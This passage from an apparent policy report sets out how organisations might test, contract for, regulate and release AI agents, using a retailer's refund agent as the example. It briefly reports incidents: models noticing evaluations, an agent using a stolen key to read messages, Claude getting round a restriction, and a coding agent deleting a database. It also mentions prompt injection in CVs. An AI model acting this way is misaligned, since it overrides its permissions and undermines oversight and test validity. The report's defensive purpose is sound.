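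Signs that a model has recognised a test weaken the results further. Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two newer Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

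The cards are most useful to the retailer for choosing a model and finding test ideas. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without authorisation. The retailer could check whether its own agent can reach any such key. It should also note the date of the card it uses, because OpenAI corrected some results and updated several tests within three weeks of publication.

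### How much suppliers disclose

The retailer is buying an agent, and much less information is available about agents than about models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition of a survey of agent products, covers 30 widely used ones. The researchers found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the 30 products had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Liarokapis (2026), in *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap*, a blog post about the survey, adds that there were no published internal safety results for 25 products and no evidence of outside testing for 23.

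A company that publishes nothing may still have run tests, and it may show the results to customers privately. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and 23% had responded by publication, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents (AI Agent Index, *Further Details*). Some companies may have published more since. Still, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance a year earlier, with plenty of information about what agents can do and little about their safety.

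The AI Agent Index also suggests that a product can become more independent after the sale. It places business agents at autonomy level 1 or 2 during design and at levels 3 to 5 once they are deployed, where a higher level means less human involvement. A test during design may therefore include much more supervision than the agent gets in daily use.

### What the retailer should ask for

Because so little is public, the retailer has to ask the supplier directly. It needs answers about these things before it signs:

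- Which configurations the supplier tested, including the versions of the model and harness, the instructions, the tools and the safeguards, with the number of runs and attacks. The retailer can mark where its own set-up differs and test those differences first.
- Which failures the supplier knows about and which it has fixed. Developers have begun to publish such lists. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. A supplier that claims to know of no failures has probably not looked very hard.
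- Which logs the retailer will get. It needs every tool call, approval and blocked action for its own cases, in a form that it can compare with its payment records.
- How much notice the supplier gives before it changes something. A newer model can be better in one respect and worse in another. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the agent tests.

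If the supplier can't say which configurations it tested, the retailer should treat the product as untested and give it less access.

### Putting it in the contract

*Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, suggests that the contract include an "authorized action profile". This sets out the agent's purpose, the systems and data it can reach, what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. For the prohibitions, the retailer can reuse the list of unacceptable outcomes from its own tests, so that the two match. The law firm also recommends logs that let someone reconstruct the agent's actions and check them against the profile.

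Mayer Brown also suggests periodic reviews and audits. As part of these, the retailer should have permission to attack the agent in a test environment that runs the same harness version as the live service. Without that permission, the supplier's security staff would mistake the retailer's red team for real criminals. The retailer should also have the right to read any outside assessment of the product.

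A clause on changes might require the supplier to give the retailer 30 days' notice of a new model or harness version and to keep the old one running until the retailer approves the new one. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the supplier would install them at once and tell the retailer the same day. The supplier can keep an old model available only as long as the developer does, so it needs a similar promise from the developer.

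The retailer should be able to suspend the agent immediately, without giving a reason or paying a penalty. It needs to hold the payment key itself and know how to cancel it, so that it can act even when the supplier's helpdesk is closed.

On liability, Mayer Brown notes that a standard clause may already cover unauthorised actions by an agent, but advises companies to confirm that such actions count as a breach. It seems fair for liability, too, to fall on whoever controls the part that failed. The supplier would pay if its harness let through a refund above the limit, and the retailer would bear the loss if it had mistakenly set the limit at £500 instead of £50. The logs would have to show which of these happened.

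Limits on liability also need attention. Suppose the supplier charges £1,000 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, or £12,000, but the refund agent could wrongly pay out up to £100,000 in a week. Whatever the two companies agree, the retailer remains responsible to its customers under UK consumer law.

### Why not let the supplier test once for everyone?

A shop with five employees has nobody who can write a prompt injection attack or build a copy of a payment system. If 500 such shops used the same product and each spent £6,000 on tests, they would spend £3 million, largely on the same cases. The supplier could hire better testers for a tenth of that, and it has enough traffic to notice rare faults. On this view, requiring every deployer to test wastes money and produces a lot of bad tests.

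The objection holds for the harness, the payment connection and everything else that all the shops share, but it is weaker where the shops differ. Ten settings that a customer can switch on or off produce 1,024 configurations, even before anyone writes instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment showed how much a short passage of instructions can change an agent's behaviour, so the supplier can't assume that the differences are harmless.

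The supplier could avoid the problem by selling a few fixed configurations that it has tested and certified. One might cap refunds at £50 per order, restrict the payment connection to issuing refunds, and prevent the shop from editing the instructions. The supplier would then control nearly everything, so it should do nearly all the testing. The shop would lose flexibility. The certificate would cover only the certified version, and the shop would still have to check that it had installed that version and that its own orders didn't confuse the agent.

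Shops could also share a set of tests. Gray Swan built a shared collection with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers, and a trade association could do the same for refunds, with a hundred cases and a program to score them. Such collections become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic dropped an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had reached that point, and OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason. A pass on a shared set is best treated as a minimum.

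Outside assessors offer skill and some independence, and a supplier could pay for one assessment and give the report to every customer. The report's value depends on how much time and access the assessors had, as Apollo's three days with Astra showed. Testing the supplier's demonstration version also doesn't show assessors what a particular shop's payment key allows the agent to do.

Narrowing an agent's permissions requires the least expertise. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic warns in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises customers to limit network access to the destinations an agent needs. A small shop can go further by letting the agent only draft refunds, which a person then pays.

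Having a person approve each refund suits small shops better than large ones. If a check takes one minute, 40 refunds a week take 40 minutes, while 2,000 take more than 33 hours. A person who approves a long stream of requests may also stop reading them properly, a problem Anthropic has acknowledged, according to Exame. Forty a week are easier to read with care.

A small shop that buys a certified configuration and pays its own refunds still has to do some testing, but it can finish in an afternoon. It can try to get past the refund limit, ask about another customer's order, leave an approval request unanswered, and switch the agent off in the middle of a case.

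## What does the law require of organisations that supply or use agents?

A five-person shop that spends an afternoon trying to break its refund agent is being prudent, but the law may not require it to. That depends largely on whether lawmakers regulate the model, the system a supplier builds around the model, or an organisation's use of that system.

The European Union's AI Act does all three. Its recitals treat a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. This is close to the engineers' distinction between a model and an agent. The Act calls both the developer of a model and the supplier of a finished system a *provider*. The retailer would be a *deployer* under the Act as well. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. The Act can also apply to a British retailer if someone uses its agent's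 output in the EU.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's duties and changed others. These are now the main ones for agents:

| Who | Main duties | Explicit duty to test? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of one of the most capable models | Evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents (Article 55) | Yes, the model | 2 August 2025 |
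| Supplier of a high-risk system | Manage risks, make human oversight possible, make the system robust (Articles 9, 14 and 15) | Yes, the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, supervise, monitor, keep logs (Article 26) | No | The same dates |
| Supplier or deployer of most other agents | Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4); tell people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | No | 2 February 2025; 2 August 2026 |

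### Duties on the developer of the model

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model itself with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (much the same as red teaming). Developers do test their models inside agents, as the system cards for Astra and Opus 5 show, but a few wrong refunds at one retailer are far too small a harm to count as systemic.

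The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). So far it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, according to a report relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

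It is unclear whether these duties cover the Hugging Face attack. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the evaluation that went wrong. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that the evaluation became such a test when the agents reached Hugging Face's live servers.

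Checking compliance is also difficult. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

Some American states also regulate the developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 concerns frontier developers too. Neither is aimed at a retailer that only buys an agent. Australia's government decided in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law. Legislation on independent evaluations has only been proposed there, so it doesn't require anyone to test.

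### Duties on the supplier of a high-risk system

Suppose the retailer also wants an agent to help hire shop staff. The agent reads applications, ranks the candidates and invites the top ten to interview by email. Recruitment is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which also includes education, creditworthiness checks, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

The agent would stay in this class even if a manager approved each shortlist. According to Legal 500, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it cannot also remove the label. The guidelines were not yet final in November 2026. The Act makes an exception for some narrow or preparatory tasks, which might cover an agent that only converts CVs to a standard layout. But the exception never covers profiling, and ranking candidates by their personal qualities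 is very probably profiling.

Article 9, as passed in 2024, requires the supplier to manage the system's risks throughout its life, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. The supplier must test the system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" it set beforehand. This comes close to the agent-level testing that the retailer's refund agent needs. The supplier of the recruitment agent might set a limit of 1% on how often hidden text in a CV changes the ranking. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, it would need about 300 different test applications without a failure. But the Act lets the supplier choose the threshold, so a limit of 5%, which requires only about 60 such applications, could also be lawful if the supplier can defend it as appropriate to the agent's purpose.

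Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cyber security, including protection against inputs designed to make a model err. The order that David C's job applicant hides in a CV fits this description, although the 2024 text doesn't use the term "prompt injection". Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Timing matters for an agent, because a manager who sees the shortlist after the agent has emailed ten candidates can override very little. The supplier would probably have to make the agent wait for approval before it sends the emails.

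The supplier of a recruitment agent generally assesses its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the amendment text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). When one company develops both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office supervises the agent, with some exceptions.

None of this applies yet. The amendment set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the original timetable. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear.

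A supplier that puts the recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027 gets a further concession. The high-risk rules won't apply to that type and model of system until its design changes significantly, although a system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This concession could last for years for a lift, but it may last only months for an agent because suppliers keep replacing models and adding tools. The recitals don't settle whether a new model in an old harness counts as a significant change. *ClawSafety* found that attack success varied considerably between models in the same harness, so the supplier would have trouble arguing that it doesn't.

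### What the retailer owes as a deployer

Article 26 sets out what the retailer would have to do as the deployer of the recruitment agent. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text, under which the retailer must:

- use the agent according to the supplier's instructions
- assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
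- make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the agent, and stop using it and alert the supplier and the authorities if it appears to present a risk even when used as instructed
- report a serious incident immediately, to the supplier first
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

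Article 26 does not explicitly require the retailer to test the agent, although people who had never seen it fail would be poorly prepared to supervise it. The supplier can make testing a requirement, because the retailer has to follow the supplier's instructions for use. If those instructions call for a test on 50 sample applications whenever the retailer changes its selection criteria, the retailer is legally required to run it. A careful supplier has good reason to include such an instruction, since it can't test every customer's configuration itself.

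Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. For recruitment agents, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, so a town council would have to make the assessment but the retailer would not. The council would describe who might be harmed and how, who will oversee the agent, and what will be done if the harm occurs. It could do all this without running the agent. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

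### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all the duties of a supplier, even if it sells nothing, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these to make by accident. Suppose the retailer has a general office agent that reads email and fills in spreadsheets, and a manager asks it to pick the best ten of 200 job applications. The retailer has probably changed the agent's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has written any code. From December 2027, it would need a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a CE mark. Smaller companies would also need the documentation, but may use a simpler form.

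The retailer might also have to do this without help. Normally, the original supplier must give a new provider its technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it access for testing. But the supplier doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general office agents therefore have a strong reason to say so in their terms. Under the draft guidelines, however, a supplier that advertises its agent for use in hiring can't keep it out of the high-risk class just by excluding that use in its terms.

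Changes to an agent that is already high-risk are harder to judge. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the supplier did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The supplier presumably foresaw that the retailer would enter its own job criteria, but is much less likely to have foreseen that the retailer would connect the agent to applicants' social media accounts. Before changing an agent, deployers should ask the supplier which changes its assessment covers.

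Article 25 also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a written agreement with whoever supplies their model or tools, covering the information and technical access they need to comply. This gives them some leverage over those companies. Breaching these obligations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500. The supplier of a refund agent has no such right to information and access, and must negotiate for them.

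### Why the refund agent carries no specific duty to test

Annex III doesn't mention refunds, order look-ups, meeting notes or travel bookings, so the refund agent and many other agents that do ordinary office work are not high-risk systems. Customers still have to know that they are dealing with AI. The supplier and the retailer both have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amendment they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. These requirements don't oblige anyone to test the agent on a refund.

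The Act's high-risk class depends on an agent's area of use, regardless of how much money or access the agent has. The class includes an agent that ranks ten applicants for a Saturday job but not one that can pay out £100,000 a week. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably have been outside it too. This classification is defensible if the aim is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but it is a poor guide to how much testing an agent needs.

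The refund agent could still be classed as high-risk later. If the retailer let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which Annex III lists.

Data protection law does mention testing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires organisations to keep personal data secure. Article 32 lists measures to use where appropriate, including a process for regularly testing whether security works. The refund agent reads names, addresses and orders, so an organisation that never checks whether the agent leaks them will have trouble showing that it complied. Article 32 wouldn't require the retailer to test for the split refund on the coffee machine, because losing money this way is not a breach of data security.

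### British regulators apply the law they already have

The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act, and its regulators apply existing law to agents. For the retailer, this mostly means consumer law. The customer whose kettle arrived cracked has 30 days to reject it and get her money back. If the agent refuses the refund on day six, the retailer has denied her a legal right, even if nobody told the agent to do so.

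The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA says in its guidance that testing is part of an agent's training and that people should regularly review how agents handle refunds and complaints. If an agent's results break the rules, the business must correct its workflow promptly.

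DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October from the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom, sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to *personal agents*, which act for consumers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators welcome personal agents but warn of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They want businesses to consider how a customer gives an agent permission to act, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how the customer can put it right.

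On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what its four member regulators expect of companies that bring personal agents to the UK. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that these companies should approach the regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and assess later product changes against those requirements. The letter coincided with the British launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent.

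Neither document creates a new legal duty, and neither is mainly about agents like the refund agent, which acts for a business. Both still undermine the excuse that an agent acted on its own. According to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*, the same regulators had taken the view in their March paper that an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law stays the same however autonomous its agent is.

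Financial firms face more specific expectations. The FCA's statement of 24 November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), is addressed to them, technology providers and social media platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA's demand that firms demonstrate that they understand their systems, including "the controls necessary to manage those risks in real time and in stress situations". The FCA's wording does not prescribe an agent-level test, but a bank could hardly demonstrate this understanding with a model's refusal rate in chat. It would need to know, for example, what its agent does when a payment system times out, and the obvious way to find out is to test the agent.

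A firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent, as The Paypers reports. The duties behind the statement are binding and include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to their customers. The FCA can impose fines, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

The FCA also warns technology companies that they may need its authorisation, depending on what their agents do. The retailer could need authorisation too if its refund agent offered a customer a loan for a better coffee machine, because it might then be acting as a credit broker.

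Organisations that handle personal data "must" be able to demonstrate on an ongoing basis how they comply with data protection law, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, written for the ICO (Malcolm, 2026). The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements. It plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, which may clarify what evidence it will accept.

### American rules for those who use automated decisions

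Unlike the New York and Illinois measures, Colorado's 2024 AI law also covers organisations that merely use AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing. As passed, it required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year. Legislators later postponed it to June 2026, and employers should check the current text before relying on the original. The recruitment agent is the sort of system the 2024 law was meant to cover, while the refund agent falls outside it, much as in the EU.

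A federal bill would go further on hacking. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. Under the bill, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability if those agents hacked other systems. This liability would give them a strong reason to test their agents, but the bill was still a proposal in early November.

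### Is a general duty of care enough?

There is a good argument that existing law already requires agent-level tests in many cases where an agent could harm people. Reasonable care depends on which harms a business could have foreseen. After PocketOS and Hugging Face, and after several experiments in which models refused requests in chat but carried them out when they had tools, no business can claim that it had no warning. The CMA includes testing among the steps it expects, the FCA wants firms to show that their controls work under stress, and the GDPR mentions regular security tests. A retailer that connected an agent to its payment system without first testing it on a copy would look careless, and a court could reach that conclusion under existing law.

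General duties also apply to new technology without having to be rewritten. A detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have required tests of a chatbot's replies but not of an agent's actions. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that his priority was making full use of existing powers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA is not asking for new powers over AI for now.

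The opposing argument is that few organisations will test their agents properly until a rule requires it. A general duty doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and it usually has consequences only after something has gone wrong. An organisation could do 30 test runs or 3,000 and be assumed to have taken reasonable care until somebody complains. Suppose tests would cost a business £6,000, and it estimates a 2% chance of a £100,000 penalty if it skips them. The expected penalty is £2,000, so the business would expect to save money by skipping the tests. The gaps that the AI Agent Index found at least suggest that general duties have not made suppliers publish much.

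In April 2026, the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) wrote that agents were creating challenges faster than existing oversight could handle, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). Companies told the DRCF they wanted rules based on outcomes and tied to how autonomous an agent is. Wiggin, a law firm, quotes the DRCF's concern that responsibility may be harder to establish when several agents interact and one error leads to others. Even when a business is clearly responsible in law, an injured customer may have no practical way to prove what happened.

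The case for an explicit rule is much stronger for failures that hurt outsiders than for failures that mainly cost the business its own money. If the refund agent wrongly pays out £32 to 20 people a week, the retailer loses about £33,000 a year and will want to test for this without legal pressure. But if it wrongly refuses 20 people a week, the retailer keeps the money, and most of those customers will give up before going to court over £32. A leaked address also harms the customer more than the retailer.

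Explicit rules have problems too. The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late, and even Article 9 lets the supplier set the thresholds. A badly written rule might accept a developer's model-level results as proof that an agent is safe, which would create paperwork but very little evidence. A narrower rule could avoid some of these problems. It might require any organisation whose agent can refuse customers something, charge them or disclose their data to record which configuration it tested, how many cases of each kind it used, and what failed. The rule would not set a pass mark, but a regulator could ask for the record as soon as complaints arrived. The retailer already has reason to keep such a record, because it would need much the same evidence to show that it had taken reasonable care.

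## How should an agent be released?

Suppose the retailer has run its refund agent on 300 varied test cases without a failure. British law sets no pass mark for such tests, so the retailer has to decide how much the agent may do on its first day. Official advice from several countries agrees on the general approach of starting with little access and close supervision, then adding access as evidence accumulates.

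The advice leaves each organisation to set the amounts. For small refunds, the retailer can base the amounts on how much money it is willing to lose. This method does not work for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as giving a customer's address to a stranger.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD published in May 2026 with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with an invented case. The refund agent could have similar faults:

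| Class of risk | The agencies' example | A similar fault in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's power to approve payments | Its payment key can also cancel other customers' refunds |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up, which lets an attacker reach account functions and then the refund system | It can still open an order after the case has closed |
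| Behaviour | Someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | It splits a £180 refund into four payments |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's false outputs | It pays because a delivery agent wrongly reports a return |
| Accountability | Several agents approve a payment together, and nobody can trace the error | Nobody can tell whether the model or the harness chose the wrong card |

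The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A Canadian edition from July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), keeps this restriction. On a strict reading, the refund agent doesn't qualify, since it moves money and reads names and addresses. But the agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, so they evidently expect some agents' tasks to involve such actions.

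A more workable reading is that the retailer has to make the task low-risk before handing it over. A refund is low-risk if the agent can pay at most £50 per order and never sees an address, but riskier if the agent holds a general-purpose payment key.

The agencies advise organisations to deploy an agent in phases, increasing its access and autonomy with each phase. Organisations should keep evaluating the agent to decide when to widen its scope and when to take access away. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until testing methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

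The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main point on 24 July, encouraging organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope.

### What the British and Australian agencies add

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised the joint guidance in a blog post, which New Business reproduces. The NCSC asks organisations to consider whether a process needs AI at all, or whether they could simplify it, drop it or automate it in a less risky way. The retailer might be able to use a fixed rule to pay every claim under £10 from a customer with no earlier claims. Hidden text in a receipt couldn't affect the decision, because no model would read the receipt.

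Before an organisation connects an agent to real systems, the NCSC also wants it to decide who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the NCSC's view that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The people responsible need the authority and incentive to intervene. For example, a supervisor whose bonus depends on how many refunds the agent completes has an incentive to leave it running.

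The NCSC published more practical advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC wrote the interim advice mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, so a refund agent needs only part of it.

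Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and to write down the "red lines" it must not cross. The retailer's list of unacceptable outcomes already records these red lines. The instructions should repeat critical rules during long tasks, because a harness may lose a rule when it shortens earlier text to make room. The NCSC adds that organisations shouldn't rely on instructions alone, or on the safeguards built into a model.

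It also recommends that agents always run in a sandbox, with connections to other systems blocked unless someone has permitted them. It suggests running agents in office hours at first, when more people are around to notice trouble, before letting them work at night or at weekends. This would barely affect the retailer, since customers can wait until morning for a refund.

The retailer should treat a new harness version as a new agent and put it through the same release gates as a new model. The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) July note attributes an agent's capability to the whole engineered system rather than to the model alone. A supplier that improves the harness's planning or its checking of outputs may therefore make the agent more capable, in good and bad ways, without changing the model. ASD has since issued separate guidance on how harnesses affect security, governance and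 operational risk, announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a more encouraging tone in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), updated in May. It presents risk management as a way to adopt agents with greater confidence and accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent once there are many. The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

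IMDA distinguishes an agent's *action-space* from its autonomy, though people often use "autonomy" for both. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so much damage because its action-space was too large. An organisation can safely give an agent a good deal of autonomy if its action-space is very small. For example, it can let an agent choose how to investigate a complaint if the agent can't pay anyone.

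The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, people observe and may audit the actions afterwards.

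Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* includes several examples that IMDA collected from companies and government bodies. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent that handles requests to its IT department. The company sorts the agent's actions by severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically oversee them. The agent resets passwords on its own, and Dayos audits these resets regularly. For moderately severe problems, the agent proposes a fix and waits for approval. It can't change anyone's permissions at all.

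The scheme is sensible, but the password example shows how hard it is to judge reversibility. Dayos counts a reset as fully reversible, which is true if the right person asked for it. If an impostor did, IT staff can reset the password again, but he will still know what he read in the email account before then. The retailer should therefore ask what someone could do with the result of an action, as well as whether it can reverse the action.

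GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, released coding agents across government in phases. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems and without external tools. GovTech used this phase to set up central logging, test the agents against attacks and make approvals less tiring for the people giving them. GovTech's account shows that a public body found a staged release practical, but a self-reported account can't show how many incidents the stages prevented.

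### Four stages for the refund agent

The retailer could turn this advice into four stages. The numbers are illustrative, and no authority requires them. A failure is anything on the retailer's list of unacceptable outcomes, or a refund that a careful employee would not have paid.

| Stage | Gate to enter it | Permissions | How to undo a mistake | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent proposes, staff act | 300 varied test cases without a failure | Reads the order in the open case; can't pay or send messages | Staff discard the draft | Anyone on the refunds team |
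| 2. Agent acts after approval | 300 real proposals without a failure | Pays up to £50 per order once a person approves | Staff cancel the payment during a one-hour hold | The supervisor on duty |
| 3. Agent acts alone within limits | 300 real requests without a failure, and a successful test of the off switch | Handles 200 cases a week in office hours, up to £50 per order; can't refuse a refund alone | Staff cancel payments held until the evening check; the retailer absorbs later losses | The supervisor, or an engineer on call |
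| 4. Limits widen | Enough checked cases to keep the possible loss affordable | One limit rises at a time | As in stage 3, and the retailer restores the previous limit | The same people, with night and weekend cover if the agent works then |

In stages 1 and 2, the retailer has to judge the agent by its original proposals, before anyone corrects them. If a supervisor changes a wrong £48 refund to £18 and the record shows only the £18, the agent will appear to have got the refund right, even though by stage 3 nobody would be there to correct it.

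Real cases are better evidence than invented ones because they include the odd orders and confusing messages that testers didn't think of. But they are weaker evidence about attacks, because the first 300 customers might include nobody who tries to cheat. The retailer therefore still needs its red team's results.

Stage 3 has a rule on refusals because a wrong refusal harms the customer but costs the retailer nothing, so a limit on payments can't catch it. If the agent proposes to refuse one case in ten, staff would have to review 20 cases a week in stage 3 and 200 at full traffic, which is manageable.

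### Least privilege during a single refund

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving every agent its own identity, explicit roles, narrow permissions and a fixed list of tools. Microsoft sells software for managing identities, but the Five Eyes agencies and the NCSC recommend much the same.

When the customer with the cracked kettle opens a case, the retailer's system could issue the agent a credential that works only for her order and expires after 30 minutes. The agent can use it to read the item, price and delivery date. It can't search for other customers or see her address, which it doesn't need because the refund goes back to the card used for the purchase.

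The agent then requests £32. The payment service checks that the request comes from the refund agent, that the order is the one in the open case, and that £32 plus any earlier refunds comes to no more than £50. It allows a single payment only if all three checks pass. It makes these checks on every request, which fixes the weakness in the agencies' example of the support agent with stale permissions.

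The agent never needs to hold the payment key. The NCSC suggests using a *proxy*, a program that sits between the agent and other systems and adds the key to approved requests. If a customer then persuades the agent to reveal all the information it has, the key won't be included. The Five Eyes agencies also advise that an agent should be unable to change its own privileges or write to the logs. Otherwise it could raise its own limits or erase evidence that it had exceeded them.

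This takes some engineering, and a small retailer will need its supplier to do it. The retailer can easily check the result by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to open somebody else's order.

### How much money is at risk?

The 300 clean test cases leave an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. With the £50 limit, the possible loss looks like this:

| | All 2,000 cases a week | A tenth, 200 cases a week |
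|---|---|---|
| Failures a week at a rate of 1% | about 20 | about 2 |
| Loss a week at £50 per failure | £1,000 | £100 |
| Loss a week if every case goes wrong | £100,000 | £10,000 |

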